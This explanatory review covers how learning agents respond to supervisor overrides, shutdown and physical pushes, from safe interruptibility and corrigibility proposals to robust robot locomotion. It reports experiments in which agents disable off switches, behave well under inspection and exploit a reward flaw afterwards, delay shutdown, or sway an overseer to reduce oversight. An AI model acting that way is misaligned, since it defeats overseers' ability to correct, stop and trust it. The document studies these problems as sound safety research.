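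P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π

An ordinary process is the special case in which the policy's choices always take effect. The function can represent a supervisor's override, a ban on certain actions or a damaged motor. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who studies how the agent would behave in other situations before letting it act.

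There are two ways for an agent to gain reward by evading such modifications. It can steer towards states where they constrain it less, as with the detour or a disabled off switch. Or it can choose its actions, or shape its policy, so as not to trigger them. Langlois and Everitt work out which of these pays under four objectives that are equivalent as long as nobody modifies the actions:

- Reward maximization. The policy should collect as much reward as possible with the modifications in force. By Proposition 1, such a policy is optimal for the modified process, so both kinds of evasion can pay. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep variations that score well, pursue this objective.
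- Bellman optimality. The table should satisfy Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected highest Q in the next state), and the policy should pick the action with the highest entry. P_A does not occur in this equation. By Proposition 2, the resulting policy is optimal for the process without modifications, and neither kind of evasion pays. Q-learning converges to it.
- Virtual policy value. An algorithm called Sarsa uses the entry for the next action in place of the highest entry. If that is the action the policy itself would pick, the result is the same as for Bellman optimality, by Proposition 3.
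- Empirical policy value. If Sarsa instead uses the next action that actually takes effect, its entries are the true values under the modifications, by Proposition 4. The agent then allows for later overrides but ignores one that would strike its current action. It can gain by avoiding the supervisor, though not by disguising its policy. In the two-route example it compares 0.328 with 0.531 and takes the detour. In some processes, no policy satisfies this objective at all.

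Which response an agent learns therefore depends on a detail of the algorithm that most users would never think of as a safety decision.

Langlois and Everitt checked these predictions in three small simulated worlds. In the first, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and then either completes it properly or exploits a flaw in the reward. In simulation, the reward is 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with "abort", which carries a penalty of 3. The honest strategy is to choose reality and complete the task properly, for a reward of 2.

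The other two worlds come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments laid out on small grids. In one, a supervisor stops the agent in a corridor half the time, unless the agent takes a detour to press a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the agent's path gives a small reward, but after drinking it the agent mostly moves at random.

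| Algorithm | Simulation or reality | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, tries to exploit; supervisor aborts (−3) | Leaves it on | Drinks |
| Sarsa with the policy's next action | Same as Q-learning (−3) | Leaves it on | Drinks |
| Sarsa with the executed next action | Chooses simulation and exploits (1) | Disables it | Avoids |
| Evolution strategy | Behaves properly in simulation, exploits in reality (3) | Disables it | Avoids |

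In the first world, each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. The evolution strategy learned by trial and error that behaving well under inspection and badly afterwards brings more reward. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the two agents with the least reward are arguably the most desirable, because they exploit the flaw in the reward openly and so reveal it. In the off-switch world, by contrast, individual runs of the second algorithm switched between strategies, probably because of a fixed learning rate.

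The whisky results show that if an algorithm ignores a supervisor's overrides, it also ignores damage that stops the agent's choices from taking effect, and so will not learn to avoid that damage.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's action probabilities directly, don't fit any of the four objectives neatly. They include PPO, a common choice for training robots. Langlois and Everitt tested a simple policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on a choice between three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, using a modification that favoured whichever options the policy made least likely. REINFORCE's final average reward was −0.54, close to the −0.46 of Q-learning, which ignores the modification. The evolution strategy reached 0.55 by learning to prefer the worst option. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE to later work, and without one there is little theoretical reason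 to expect a typical robot policy to be indifferent even to overrides.

### Safe interruptibility, the earlier result

Orseau and Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that Q-learning can ignore interruptions when it learns. They were concerned that an agent that expects to lose reward when interrupted would learn to disable the red button used to interrupt it, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes in its announcement, *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

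In Orseau and Armstrong's setup, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with a fixed one, such as "go back to the charging station". Learning is safely interruptible if the agent still ends up with a policy that would be optimal in a world without interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the probability that an interruption takes effect must stay below 1 during learning, or the agent might never find the optimal policy, but should approach 1 in the long run so that people can rely on it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it explores enough, and that Sarsa is too after a small change.

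Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one policy from actions another one chose, and Leike and colleagues thought this was why it is indifferent to overrides. Langlois and Everitt's second algorithm is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but still ignores overrides. Indifference depends on whether the update uses the action the agent would choose next or the one a supervisor lets it take.

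Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that safe interruptibility works only if the agent's states leave out the agent itself and any shutdown signals. Suppose that, in the doorway example, the supervisor tosses his coin early and switches on a red light whenever he is going to stop the agent. "Doorway with red light" then becomes a separate state. The agent never gets to go forward in that state, so the table's entry for going forward there stays at zero. This lowers the short route's value to 0.328, and Q-learning takes the detour. If the supervisor occasionally let the agent through on red during training, the entry would rise to 0.81 and the agent would again be indifferent to interruption. This is one reason for keeping the probability of an effective interruption below 1, although a stop signal that sometimes fails is undesirable in a dangerous machine.

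### Why a shove differs from an override

So far the supervisor has intervened through the agent's commands. Suppose instead that he can only intervene physically, and that on tails he pushes the agent into the bay and blocks the way out. The agent commanded "forward" and its motors carried out "forward", so the record shows "forward" followed by the bay. Half of the updates now pull the doorway's entry for "forward" towards zero and half towards 0.81, so it settles at 0.405. The short route then has a value of 0.328 at the start, and Q-learning takes the detour, although the supervisor stops the agent as often as before and for the same reasons.

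If the agent can resist shoves, it will learn to do that too. Suppose it can brace itself in the doorway, which takes one extra step but stops a shove from moving it. The short route then takes five steps and is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590, more than the detour, so Q-learning settles on bracing. The same algorithm would not learn to brace against overrides, because in its table bracing only lowers the value of the route from 0.656 to 0.590.

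In Langlois and Everitt's terms, an override changes P_A and a shove changes P. Their four objectives treat P_A differently, but under all four the agent seeks the best policy for whatever P is. The theory therefore predicts that an agent trained with shoves will learn to avoid or counter them under any of the four objectives, if the shoves reduce its reward and some available action helps. The agent has no reason to counter a shove that moves it towards its goal faster. Leike and colleagues make a similar distinction when they note that Orseau and Armstrong's solution substitutes a different action, whereas the supervisor in their own off-switch world holds the agent in place.

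The prediction assumes that the record contains the action that took effect. In Langlois and Everitt's update rules for Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa, the algorithm submits a policy, observes which action the environment executed, and updates the entry for that action. But a programmer could easily log the policy's output instead, especially if the override happens in separate software later in the pipeline. That would also remove the indifference to overrides, because half of the records of "forward" in the doorway would then lead to the bay, as with the shove, and the value of the short route would fall to 0.328.

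Langlois and Everitt make the same point about the whisky, where the effect would be welcome. If the algorithm observed the agent's action before drunkenness modified it, Q-learning would treat the modification as part of P and learn to avoid the whisky. They add that this works only when the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state, so a supervisor who judges the policy as a whole cannot be treated as part of P.

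In principle, an engineer could instead make a push count as an override. The disturbance observer on the cart from the previous section might estimate that a person is pushing with 20 N while the motor supplies 5 N. If the training record listed the action as 25 N, Q-learning would learn what a force of 25 N does, and nothing about the person. This works only if the motor could have produced the total force itself and the reward doesn't depend on who supplied it. A cruder method is to discard every step during which somebody pushed. Typical robot training does neither, and records only the joint targets that the policy chose and where the body went, whether or not something pushed it.

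These results are for tabular learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action, and the convergence proofs require every action to take effect repeatedly in every state. They don't guarantee convergence for neural networks. The theory also describes agents that are still learning. A finished policy that never encountered shoves or supervisors in training had no chance to learn to avoid them, though it may still resist a push for the reasons that apply to the cart.

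### Attempts to remove the incentive

Relying on Q-learning's failure to account for interruptions limits which algorithms can be used. Two recent proposals instead change the reward so that even a reward-maximising agent has no reason to avoid being stopped.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid shutdown or changes to its goal that arrive through proper channels. His corrigibility transformation turns an ordinary goal into a corrigible one. It first attaches a free choice to every action: accept or refuse any update that arrives during this step. If refusing costs nothing, there is no point in paying for a detour or sabotaging a button. The training program then estimates how much reward each action would bring under the original goal if the agent refused updates, and pays the agent

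new reward = estimated value of the action with refusal + a small bonus for accepting

with a discount factor of zero, so that only the immediate payment counts. In the two-route example, the estimates with refusal are 0.656 for the short route and 0.531 for the detour, and the bonus for accepting is available on either. The best choice is to take the short route and accept being stopped. Hudson proves that this costs no performance before an update arrives, provided that the original goal places no value on preventing updates for its own sake and that the surroundings do not otherwise respond to which goal the agent has.

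He tested this on small neural networks in two gridworlds. In the first, the path to the goal crossed two tiles that each sent a shutdown signal with 90 percent probability, one a proper channel and the other an improper one. A button could disable each tile. The agent was meant to disable the improper tile and accept shutdown from the proper one. When only the proper tile was active, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 92 percent of 64 training runs, about as often as the tile sent a signal. Ordinary agents did so in 8 percent. Agents that could not refuse shutdown accepted it in 2 percent, because most had learned to avoid it earlier by pressing the button, as reward maximization predicts.

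In the second gridworld, agents gathered fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update to a policy that takes only ripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, agents with the transformed goal accepted 98 percent of updates, and ordinary agents accepted 5 percent. Agents given a large fixed reward for accepting accepted 96 percent of updates when fruit was plentiful but only 74 percent when it was scarce, compared with 95 percent for agents with the transformed goal.

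Whether this would help someone who pushes a robot depends on what the designer counts as a proper channel. Hudson leaves that open, and his first experiment treats disabling the improper tile as a success. If only a stop command counts as a proper channel, an agent with a perfectly corrigible goal may still resist the push.

The other proposal tries to make agents neutral about how long they run. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, place an agent in the same gridworld many times over, with no memory of earlier runs. The agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. A coin of value c pays

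reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible run lengths, a counts how often the agent has already chosen the present length, m is the most that it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant below 1. Suppose that λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in both of its first two runs. In the third, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and 1.11 for a short one. Since the agent cannot remember which length is due, its best strategy is to choose between them at random and collect as much as it can in either.

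Cullen and colleagues trained networks with two standard algorithms and tested them in gridworlds not used in training. Agents trained with ordinary rewards always settled on one length. Agents trained with the new rewards scored about 0.75 on a measure of randomness that runs from 0 to 1 when there are two lengths. These agents also collected about 74 percent of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64 to 67 percent for the ordinary agents. The small language model Llama-3.2-3B, given written descriptions of such choices, delayed its shutdown in 436 of 1,000 test cases after training with the new rewards and in all 1,000 after ordinary training.

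A further test, closer to real oversight, used 100 prompts in which the language model could gain expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. It did so 91 percent of the time after ordinary training and 47 percent after training with the new rewards. The drop is large, but the model had two options, so 47 percent is about what random choice would produce. The model may have learned to randomise between the options without learning to favour the one that preserves oversight.

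Hudson argues on theoretical grounds that agents that act as though they cannot affect how long they will run may perform badly or still resist correction, because their choices can depend heavily on what would happen in very unlikely cases. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are simple and that further tests are needed to show whether choosing randomly in these tasks leads agents to accept shutdown in more realistic ones. They also cite several experiments in which leading language models resisted shutdown in toy settings, but do not attribute that resistance to robustness training.

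## How policies are trained to withstand unknown forces

A robot that learns by trial and error learns to counter the pushes it meets in training, which usually come from a simulator rather than a person. How the robot responds when a person later pushes it therefore depends largely on which forces its designers simulated and what behavior they rewarded during training.

### Random pushes

Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025), in *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, used domain randomization to train a four-legged robot to walk at a commanded velocity. They ran 4,096 simulated robots at once, in episodes of 20 seconds. The simulator drew these quantities at random, among others:

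| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Extra load on the trunk | −1 to 3 kg |
| Ground friction | 0.3 to 1.25 times the standard value |
| Change in gravity | −1 to 1 m/s² |
| Motor strength | 90 to 110 percent |
| Delay | 0 to 15 milliseconds |
| Push on the robot | 50 to 150 N in a random horizontal direction, every 6 seconds |

Each push had an impulse (force multiplied by duration) of 8 to 15 N·s, so no push lasted longer than about 0.3 seconds.

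The reward stayed the same throughout. Its term with the largest positive weight pays, per second,

1.5 × exp(−4 × (commanded velocity − actual velocity)²)

If a push sends the robot sideways at 0.5 m/s, this term drops from 1.5 to about 0.55, then returns to 1.5 as the robot recovers its commanded velocity. The formula doesn't include the push or any reason for it. The program also ends the episode if the robot falls, so the robot receives no further reward.

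This reward specifies a velocity for the robot but not a path. If a shove moves the robot half a metre to the left, the policy loses no reward by walking on from there, so a person who wants the robot further left can move it there with a single shove. If she wants it to walk more slowly and holds it back, the policy can gain reward by pulling against her.

The policy receives the command, the robot's own velocity and tilt, its joint measurements and its last action, but not the force of the push. Only the critic receives that force. This second network estimates future reward to guide training, and engineers discard it afterwards. The last action gives the policy a small but useful memory, because a policy that repeats its last action plus a small multiple of the current error performs integral action. Spoljaric and colleagues did not test whether training had produced anything like this.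 Training with pushes that last a fraction of a second does little to encourage integral action, though training with a steady extra load encourages it more.

They then tested six policies that set joint stiffness in different ways. Each push lasted a tenth of a second, with a force of 50 to 300 N. The strongest delivered an impulse of 30 N·s, twice the largest in training. A policy passed a trial if the robot walked for five seconds without falling. The policy that chose one stiffness for each leg passed 99.7 percent of trials with pushes below 150 N and 85.7 percent of all trials. The six policies' pass rates over all trials ranged from 82 to 90 percent.

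These totals include many easy pushes. Assuming the test forces were spread evenly over the range, the leg-stiffness policy survived only about 59 percent of pushes above 250 N. Pushes from the side were the hardest. The tests ran in the same simulator as the training, and a robot passed whether it staggered several steps or barely moved. The results are good evidence that robustness extends somewhat beyond the training range, but they don't measure how closely a robot keeps to its course.

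In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, increasing the random variation as the policy improved. Its researchers then put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and prodded the hand and cube with a toy giraffe. The training had included none of these disturbances, but the hand could still make most of its moves, though less well than usual. It carried on with the cube even when people deliberately interfered by prodding it.

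### An opponent that chooses the pushes

Random pushes seldom strike at the worst possible moment, so adversarial training searches for that moment. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues write in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that Morimoto and Doya brought the game behind H-infinity control into reinforcement learning in 2005, with a "disturber" that learns alongside the controller. Pinto and colleagues extended the idea to deep neural networks.

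Let μ be the robot's policy, ν the opponent's policy and R(μ, ν) the total reward that the robot collects when both act. The robot's policy should achieve

max over μ of (min over ν of R(μ, ν))

At every step the opponent receives the robot's reward with its sign reversed, so whatever one gains the other loses. Training alternates between them:

1. Both networks start with random parameters.
2. The program holds the opponent fixed, runs simulations in which both act, and adjusts the robot's policy to raise R.
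3. It holds the robot's policy fixed, runs more simulations, and adjusts the opponent to lower R.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, in most of Pinto and colleagues' tasks 500 times.

Here the opponent pushes on the robot's body directly, whereas in Tessler and colleagues' action-robust processes it acts through the robot's own commands. For a simulated two-legged walker, it applied forces to both feet. The designer limits the opponent's strength. A limit of zero reduces the method to ordinary training, and an opponent that is too strong makes learning unstable or the task impossible.

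Opponents learned to time their pushes. In one task, a cart balances a pole by moving underneath it. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the opponent pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep it from falling. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task. With no disturbance, their best adversarially trained walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best ordinary one. On two of the other tasks, the adversarially trained policies scored about one percent lower than the ordinary ones. When the researchers trained new opponents against the finished policies, the adversarially trained policies performed better than the ordinary ones.

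"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" compares the simplest kind of opponent, one that can take the same actions as the robot, to a driving instructor who fights a student for control of a dual-control car. This instructor always tries to lower the student's reward, so the student gains nothing by giving way.

The worst-case guarantee holds only at the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) explains that this equilibrium is typically hard to find in training because the optimization problem has an irregular shape. A finished policy may therefore have weak spots that its opponent never found. A person pushing the robot might happen to exploit one, but could not rely on this to correct the robot.

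### Inferring hidden conditions from recent motion

A policy trained with domain randomization alone often has to be a cautious compromise between surfaces such as ice and concrete. History-based adaptation lets a policy identify which surface the robot is walking on. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a 12 kg four-legged robot in two phases.

In the first phase, the simulator supplies the hidden conditions as 17 numbers: the load and its position, the strength of each of the twelve motors, and the friction and height of the ground. An encoder network compresses these to eight numbers, which the policy receives along with the robot's joint measurements and last action. Training adjusts the encoder and the policy together, rewarding forward walking at up to 0.35 m/s and penalising sideways movement, jerkiness and wasted effort.

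A real robot does not have access to the 17 numbers, so in the second phase another network learns to estimate the eight compressed ones from the last half second of movements and commands. The simulator supplies the correct values, and training minimises the squared difference between them and the estimate. The estimate is possible because the same command produces a different movement on ice or under a load. The disturbance observer on the cart works in a similar way, but an engineer writes its equation instead of training a network. On the real robot, the network updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy acts a hundred times a second.

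In simulated tests with somewhat wider conditions than in training, robots with this method succeeded in 73.5 percent of trials. Robots trained with domain randomization alone succeeded in 62.4 percent, robots that received the true eight numbers in 76.2 percent, and robots that tried to estimate the original 17 numbers in 56.5 percent. Kumar and colleagues explain that the eight numbers don't have to be correct as long as they lead to the right action. They also say that some conditions have identical effects on what the robot can measure, and that compressing the 17 numbers into eight partly avoids the need to tell these conditions apart.

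None of their 17 numbers represents an outside force, and they used rough ground in training instead of an explicit reward for withstanding pushes. If someone pulled on the robot, the network could represent the pull only through the numbers meant for loads, motors and floors. Later accounts define the method more broadly. *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust, Adaptive Policies using Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation* (2023) lists external disturbances, mass and drag among the hidden conditions.

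Outdoors, the real robot crossed tall vegetation and bushes in every trial. Kumar and colleagues note that it had to "power through" some of the obstructions that caught its feet. It might well have responded the same way to a person holding one of its feet.

### What a policy learns about a force

Several experiments indicate that policies respond to the size and direction of a force. In one simulated trial, Spoljaric and colleagues pushed their robot from the front left with 190 N. Under the policy that set a stiffness for each leg, the robot stiffened the legs on the far side, relaxed those on the near side and recovered, but it fell under two policies with fixed stiffness. On the real robot, the same policy stiffened the legs when someone added a 5 kg load and relaxed them when the load was removed.

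Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CHIP*, offer evidence of a different kind. They trained a humanoid to yield by a chosen amount. The simulator pushed on its hands with random forces of up to 40 N for one to three seconds at a time. Meanwhile, the program showed the policy a false target:

target shown = intended position − force/k

where k is the chosen stiffness. It then rewarded the policy for keeping the hand at the intended position. To earn the reward, the policy had to let the push carry the hand away from the target it could see, by exactly force/k. It had no force sensor, only a record of its last ten steps, and Chen and colleagues infer that it estimates the force implicitly.

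A plain spring also gives way by the force divided by its stiffness k, without estimating anything, but a soft spring would lag behind fast movements and sag under the arm's own weight. When nothing pushed on the humanoid, its hands and head stayed within about 2 cm of their targets on average, relative to its body, at every softness the researchers measured. This supports their inference that the network estimates the force, although they did not look for the estimate inside it.

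In the same work, training robots to resist forces made them worse at lifting an object together. Pairs of humanoids had to lift four different objects, with five attempts at each. Robots trained to yield succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, robots that had met no forces in training succeeded in 8, and robots trained to resist succeeded in only 1. The robots trained to resist opposed their partner's grip as they would any other outside force, so the two pressed on the object so hard that it slipped out of position. Twenty attempts are few, but the difference is large. The person who pushed against the cart's integral controller ended up in the same kind of contest.

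Such policies can also encode what causes a force when different causes call for different actions. When Kumar and colleagues' robot stepped onto an oily plastic sheet, two of its eight estimated numbers changed. They stayed changed after the robot regained its normal gait, so they still encoded that the floor was slippery. Training had rewarded different ways of walking on slippery floors and under heavy loads.

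None of these training programs labelled whether a force came from a person or from something else, such as a branch, and none rewarded different responses to the two. If a policy senses only its own body and two forces produce exactly the same sequence of measurements, every number inside the network is also the same, so the network cannot encode which force came from a person. Real hands and branches rarely push in exactly the same way, so a network might learn some of the difference by accident.

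### Theorems about robust agents

Some theorems seem to imply that robustness requires much more knowledge than this. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. They regard the result as a more precise version of Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem.

A causal model consists of arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each effect given its direct causes. Unlike correlations alone, it predicts what happens when somebody interferes. Suppose wind bends trees and pushes a robot, so that bent trees predict pushes. If a gardener ties the trees upright, the wind still pushes, but a robot that had learned only the correlation would stop bracing itself.

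The theorem has four main conditions:

- The agent performs well after any "local intervention" on any variable in its environment, and after any random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention might fix a variable at some value, shift it by a constant or hide it from the agent.
- In each altered environment, the agent's expected utility (its score) falls short of the best possible by at most δ, which Richens and Everitt call regret.
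- The agent's decision affects its utility without changing the environment. They call such tasks unmediated.
- The best decision depends on the environment.

Under these conditions, an observer who sees how the agent's policy changes can reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the utility, except in finely tuned cases. The reconstruction is exact if δ is zero, and for small δ the error grows in proportion to δ.

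A small example illustrates the idea behind the proof. A robot scores a point if it braces when a gust comes, or relaxes when none does. It should brace whenever a gust is more likely than not. An experimenter announces that she will produce a gust with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural probability of a gust is p, the total probability is

q + (1 − q) × p

She raises q until the robot switches from relaxing to bracing, at q = 0.375. The total must be 0.5 at that point, so p is 0.2. She asks only about bracing, but she can work out from the answers how likely gusts are. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, extends this idea to indirect causes. To control its utility despite interference, an agent has to know how the direct causes of the utility work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

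Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, varied the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their agent can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They proved that its policy determines the probability P of every transition in the environment, with an error of at most

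√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

An observer can estimate the probability that a certain step slips by giving the agent a choice of two goals. The agent can aim for the step to slip at most k times in the next 100 attempts, or more than k times. If the step slips 30 percent of the time, a competent agent changes its choice near k = 30. With n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error in the estimate is at most 0.075.

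Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model. Their main theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and does not act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though the version for agents that randomise requires δ to be below one half. Richens and colleagues conclude from the 2024 and 2025 results together that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

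### Whether random pushes meet the conditions

Training with random pushes meets few of the 2024 theorem's conditions. Spoljaric and colleagues varied forces, loads, friction and several other quantities in simulation, but the theorem requires good performance after interventions on everything that influences the reward. It also requires nearly optimal behaviour in each altered environment, whereas a policy trained only with domain randomization follows one compromise for all of them. The gap between 62.4 and 76.2 percent in Kumar and colleagues' tests suggests that this compromise can reduce performance substantially, and with so much regret, an observer could recover at most a crude model.

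Two other apparent obstacles to applying Richens and Everitt's theorem to robots matter less. The theorem assumes that the agent is told how its environment has changed, whereas a robot isn't told that it is about to be pushed. But adapting without being told is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge as the easier task. The theorem also excludes tasks in which actions change the environment, as a robot's movements do. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version that covers these tasks.

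The 2025 theorem doesn't apply to these walking robots either, because a robot that only follows a velocity command has one simple kind of goal and never has to plan a sequence of goals.

Even a policy that met every condition would learn only about its training environment. In domain randomization, a random number generator chooses each push, independently of anything the robot or anyone else does. The correct causal model of such an environment has arrows from the force to the robot's motion but none into the force. The policy could represent this model perfectly and still contain no information about people, because there are no people in the simulation.

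Adversarial training is a partial exception, because an adversary observes the robot and chooses forces to make it fail. A policy that learned to predict the adversary would have something like a model of an agent, but only of an agent that always works against it. If the policy applied this model to people, it would treat their corrections as attacks.

Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem doesn't cover overrides, because they exclude changes to the agent's own decision. The theorem therefore doesn't establish what a policy must learn in order to perform well when a supervisor replaces its actions.

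### When robustness would require a model of people

A robot resisting a push that it can already sense needs to know the push's strength and direction. If the robot has enough control authority and only has to keep its velocity, its best response does not depend on the source of the force. The internal model principle led to the same result for the cart.

The source of a force starts to matter when the robot has to act before it feels the force. For example, a robot might withstand a 300 N sideways shove only if it widens its stance beforehand. Richens and Everitt's interventions include hiding inputs from the agent. If a robot had to perform nearly as well with its information about forces hidden, it would have to predict the forces from their causes.

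Suppose a delivery robot works in a hospital corridor where nurses push it aside whenever they need to get a bed past, often just after an alarm sounds. A robot that had learned to brace at the alarm would be unprepared when the hospital switched to silent pagers, and would brace unnecessarily during an alarm test. To withstand pushes through all such changes, it would have to model the approaching bed as the reason nurses push and the alarm as something that only tends to accompany it. This is already a modest model of what people do and, to some extent, of what they want. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes the kind of calculation the robot would need if nobody told it about the pagers, in which the agent keeps a joint estimate of its current state and of which version of the environment it is in.

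Such a model would not make the robot move aside. If its reward still came from staying on course, the robot would use the model of the nurses to brace earlier or take another corridor. Its designers would have to reward it for moving aside, or give it some other reason to treat a nurse's push as information about what it should do.

This complicates Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal to do without human models. A robot can become robust to random forces without learning anything about people, so this kind of robustness is compatible with the proposal. But where human actions affect the reward, the theorems imply that an agent that performs near-optimally across all the ways people might change their behaviour would have learned how those actions come about, whether or not its designers wanted it to.

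## Measured responses of force-trained robots to a sustained pull

A robot trained under outside forces might resist a person because of the forces themselves or because of how the reward scored its behaviour under them. Li and colleagues separated these influences by training three versions of a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, and testing each in simulation under the same pulling forces.

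### The same forces with different rewards

| Policy | Sustained pulls in training | Reward during a pull |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | (no pulls) |
| Force-trained | Yes | Task reward, unchanged |
| CompliantBot | Yes | Reward for a low force, in place of the task reward |

The three policies share a network design and control the joints in the same way. The ordinary policy's training still included its controller's standard domain randomization.

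Each training pull came from a virtual spring that joined one part of the robot's body to a nearby fixed point. The force grew with the distance to that point, up to 50 N, so the robot could reduce it by moving towards the point. In a typical episode, the robot performed its task without a pull, then with one for a while, then without one again.

CompliantBot's reward at each step is

reward = w × task reward + 2 × (1 − w) × exp(−F/β) + other terms

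Here F is the sum of the sizes of the pull along the three axes, and β sets how quickly the reward falls as the pull gets stronger. The other terms mostly discourage jerky movement and overextended joints. The weight w is 1 when nothing pulls on the robot. Li and colleagues describe reducing w during a pull. With the target force of zero that they tested, their formula sets w to 0, so the robot receives no task reward until the pull ends.

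Unlike the force-trained policy, CompliantBot earns reward for lowering the force and loses none by neglecting its task. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

### How far the robots moved

In the main test, the robot imitated recorded human motions while a constant force pulled on it. Li and colleagues tested each policy in 224 scenarios, which combined two starting points, seven places on the body, eight horizontal directions and two forces (5 N, about the weight of half a litre of water, and 10 N). Each run lasted ten seconds, with the pull from the second to the fifth. They measured how far the pulled body part moved in the direction of the pull, relative to the same policy's run without a pull, averaged over the last second of the pull. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

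| Policy | Displacement | Runs completed | Added tracking error after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.96 cm | 97.5% | 0.58 mm |
| Force-trained | 6.80 cm | 97.3% | 0.24 mm |
| CompliantBot | 18.75 cm | 99.8% | 0.19 mm |

The force-trained robot moved about a third less than the ordinary one under the same pulls. Each version was trained only twice, but its two runs agreed to within half a centimetre, far less than the gaps between versions. In tests at ten stages of training, the ordinary and force-trained policies both tended to yield less as training went on, and the force-trained one ended up yielding least. CompliantBot's displacement fluctuated but stayed large.

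Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with robots that walked forward at a commanded 0.5 m/s while a force pulled the right wrist sideways for three seconds. They also tried a 20 N/m spring attached to a fixed point to one side.

| Policy | 5 N | 10 N | Spring | Average spring force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.75 cm | 27.10 cm | 14.82 cm | 13.49 N |
| Force-trained | 9.85 cm | 20.03 cm | 16.90 cm | 14.37 N |
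| CompliantBot | 17.62 cm | 39.38 cm | 19.78 cm | 10.28 N |

Every walker stayed up in every run. Under constant forces, the walkers ranked in the same order as before. Doubling the pull roughly doubled the displacement of the ordinary and force-trained walkers, as it would for the linear cart. Each figure averages 192 runs of a single trained policy, so the walking results do not show how much the figures would change if training were repeated.

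The spring was an exception, because it pulled harder on the force-trained walker even though that walker moved further than the ordinary one. Li and colleagues do not explain this, but part of the reason is probably that the robot was walking away from the spring's anchor. Do, Trinh and colleagues (2026) point out in *CompliantWBC* that when the anchor is fixed in the world, the force grows as the robot walks away. At exactly 0.5 m/s, the robot would cover 1.5 m during the pull, and this forward stretch alone would produce an average force of 15 N. The spring held CompliantBot back, but the force-trained walker's 14.37 N is close to 15 N, which suggests that it kept nearer to its commanded speed and so stretched the spring further.

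This doesn't explain why the force-trained walker also moved further sideways. A backward pull on one wrist may have turned it. The displacement figure counts only movement in the spring's initial direction, so it measures yielding poorly once the pull changes direction. When the robots imitated motions instead of walking at a set speed, the force-trained policy yielded least under springs too.

### Why practice with forces can increase resistance

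The task reward for imitating a motion is at most 5 points per step, and is highest when the robot's body parts match the planned motion in position, orientation and velocity. The force-trained policy gets no reward for letting a pulled wrist move with the pull. Any deviation from the planned motion counts as an error, so the best response to a pull is to cancel it.

The ordinary policy has the same incentive, which may be why it also stiffened during training. But it was never trained with a sustained pull, so unlike the force-trained policy, it could not learn which joint commands counter one. CompliantBot was trained with the same distribution of pulls as the force-trained policy and moved almost three times as far, because its reward favoured a different response. Training with forces makes a policy better at whatever behaviour its reward favours while the forces are applied.

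In training, CompliantBot could always weaken a pull by moving towards the anchor. It also yielded in the constant-force tests, where the pull stayed the same however far it moved.

Li and colleagues report one average over the final second, not whether the displacement shrank during the pull. Their measurements therefore don't show whether the force-trained policy had learned something like the cart's integral action, and greater stiffness alone could explain the result.

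### Impedance and admittance control

Classical robotics prescribes yielding with an equation instead of encouraging it with a reward. For a robot's hand, the standard form is

M × acceleration + D × velocity + K × (position − planned position) = outside force

An engineer chooses the mass M, damping D and stiffness K, and the controller makes the hand move as if it had them. A steady force therefore displaces the hand by force/K.

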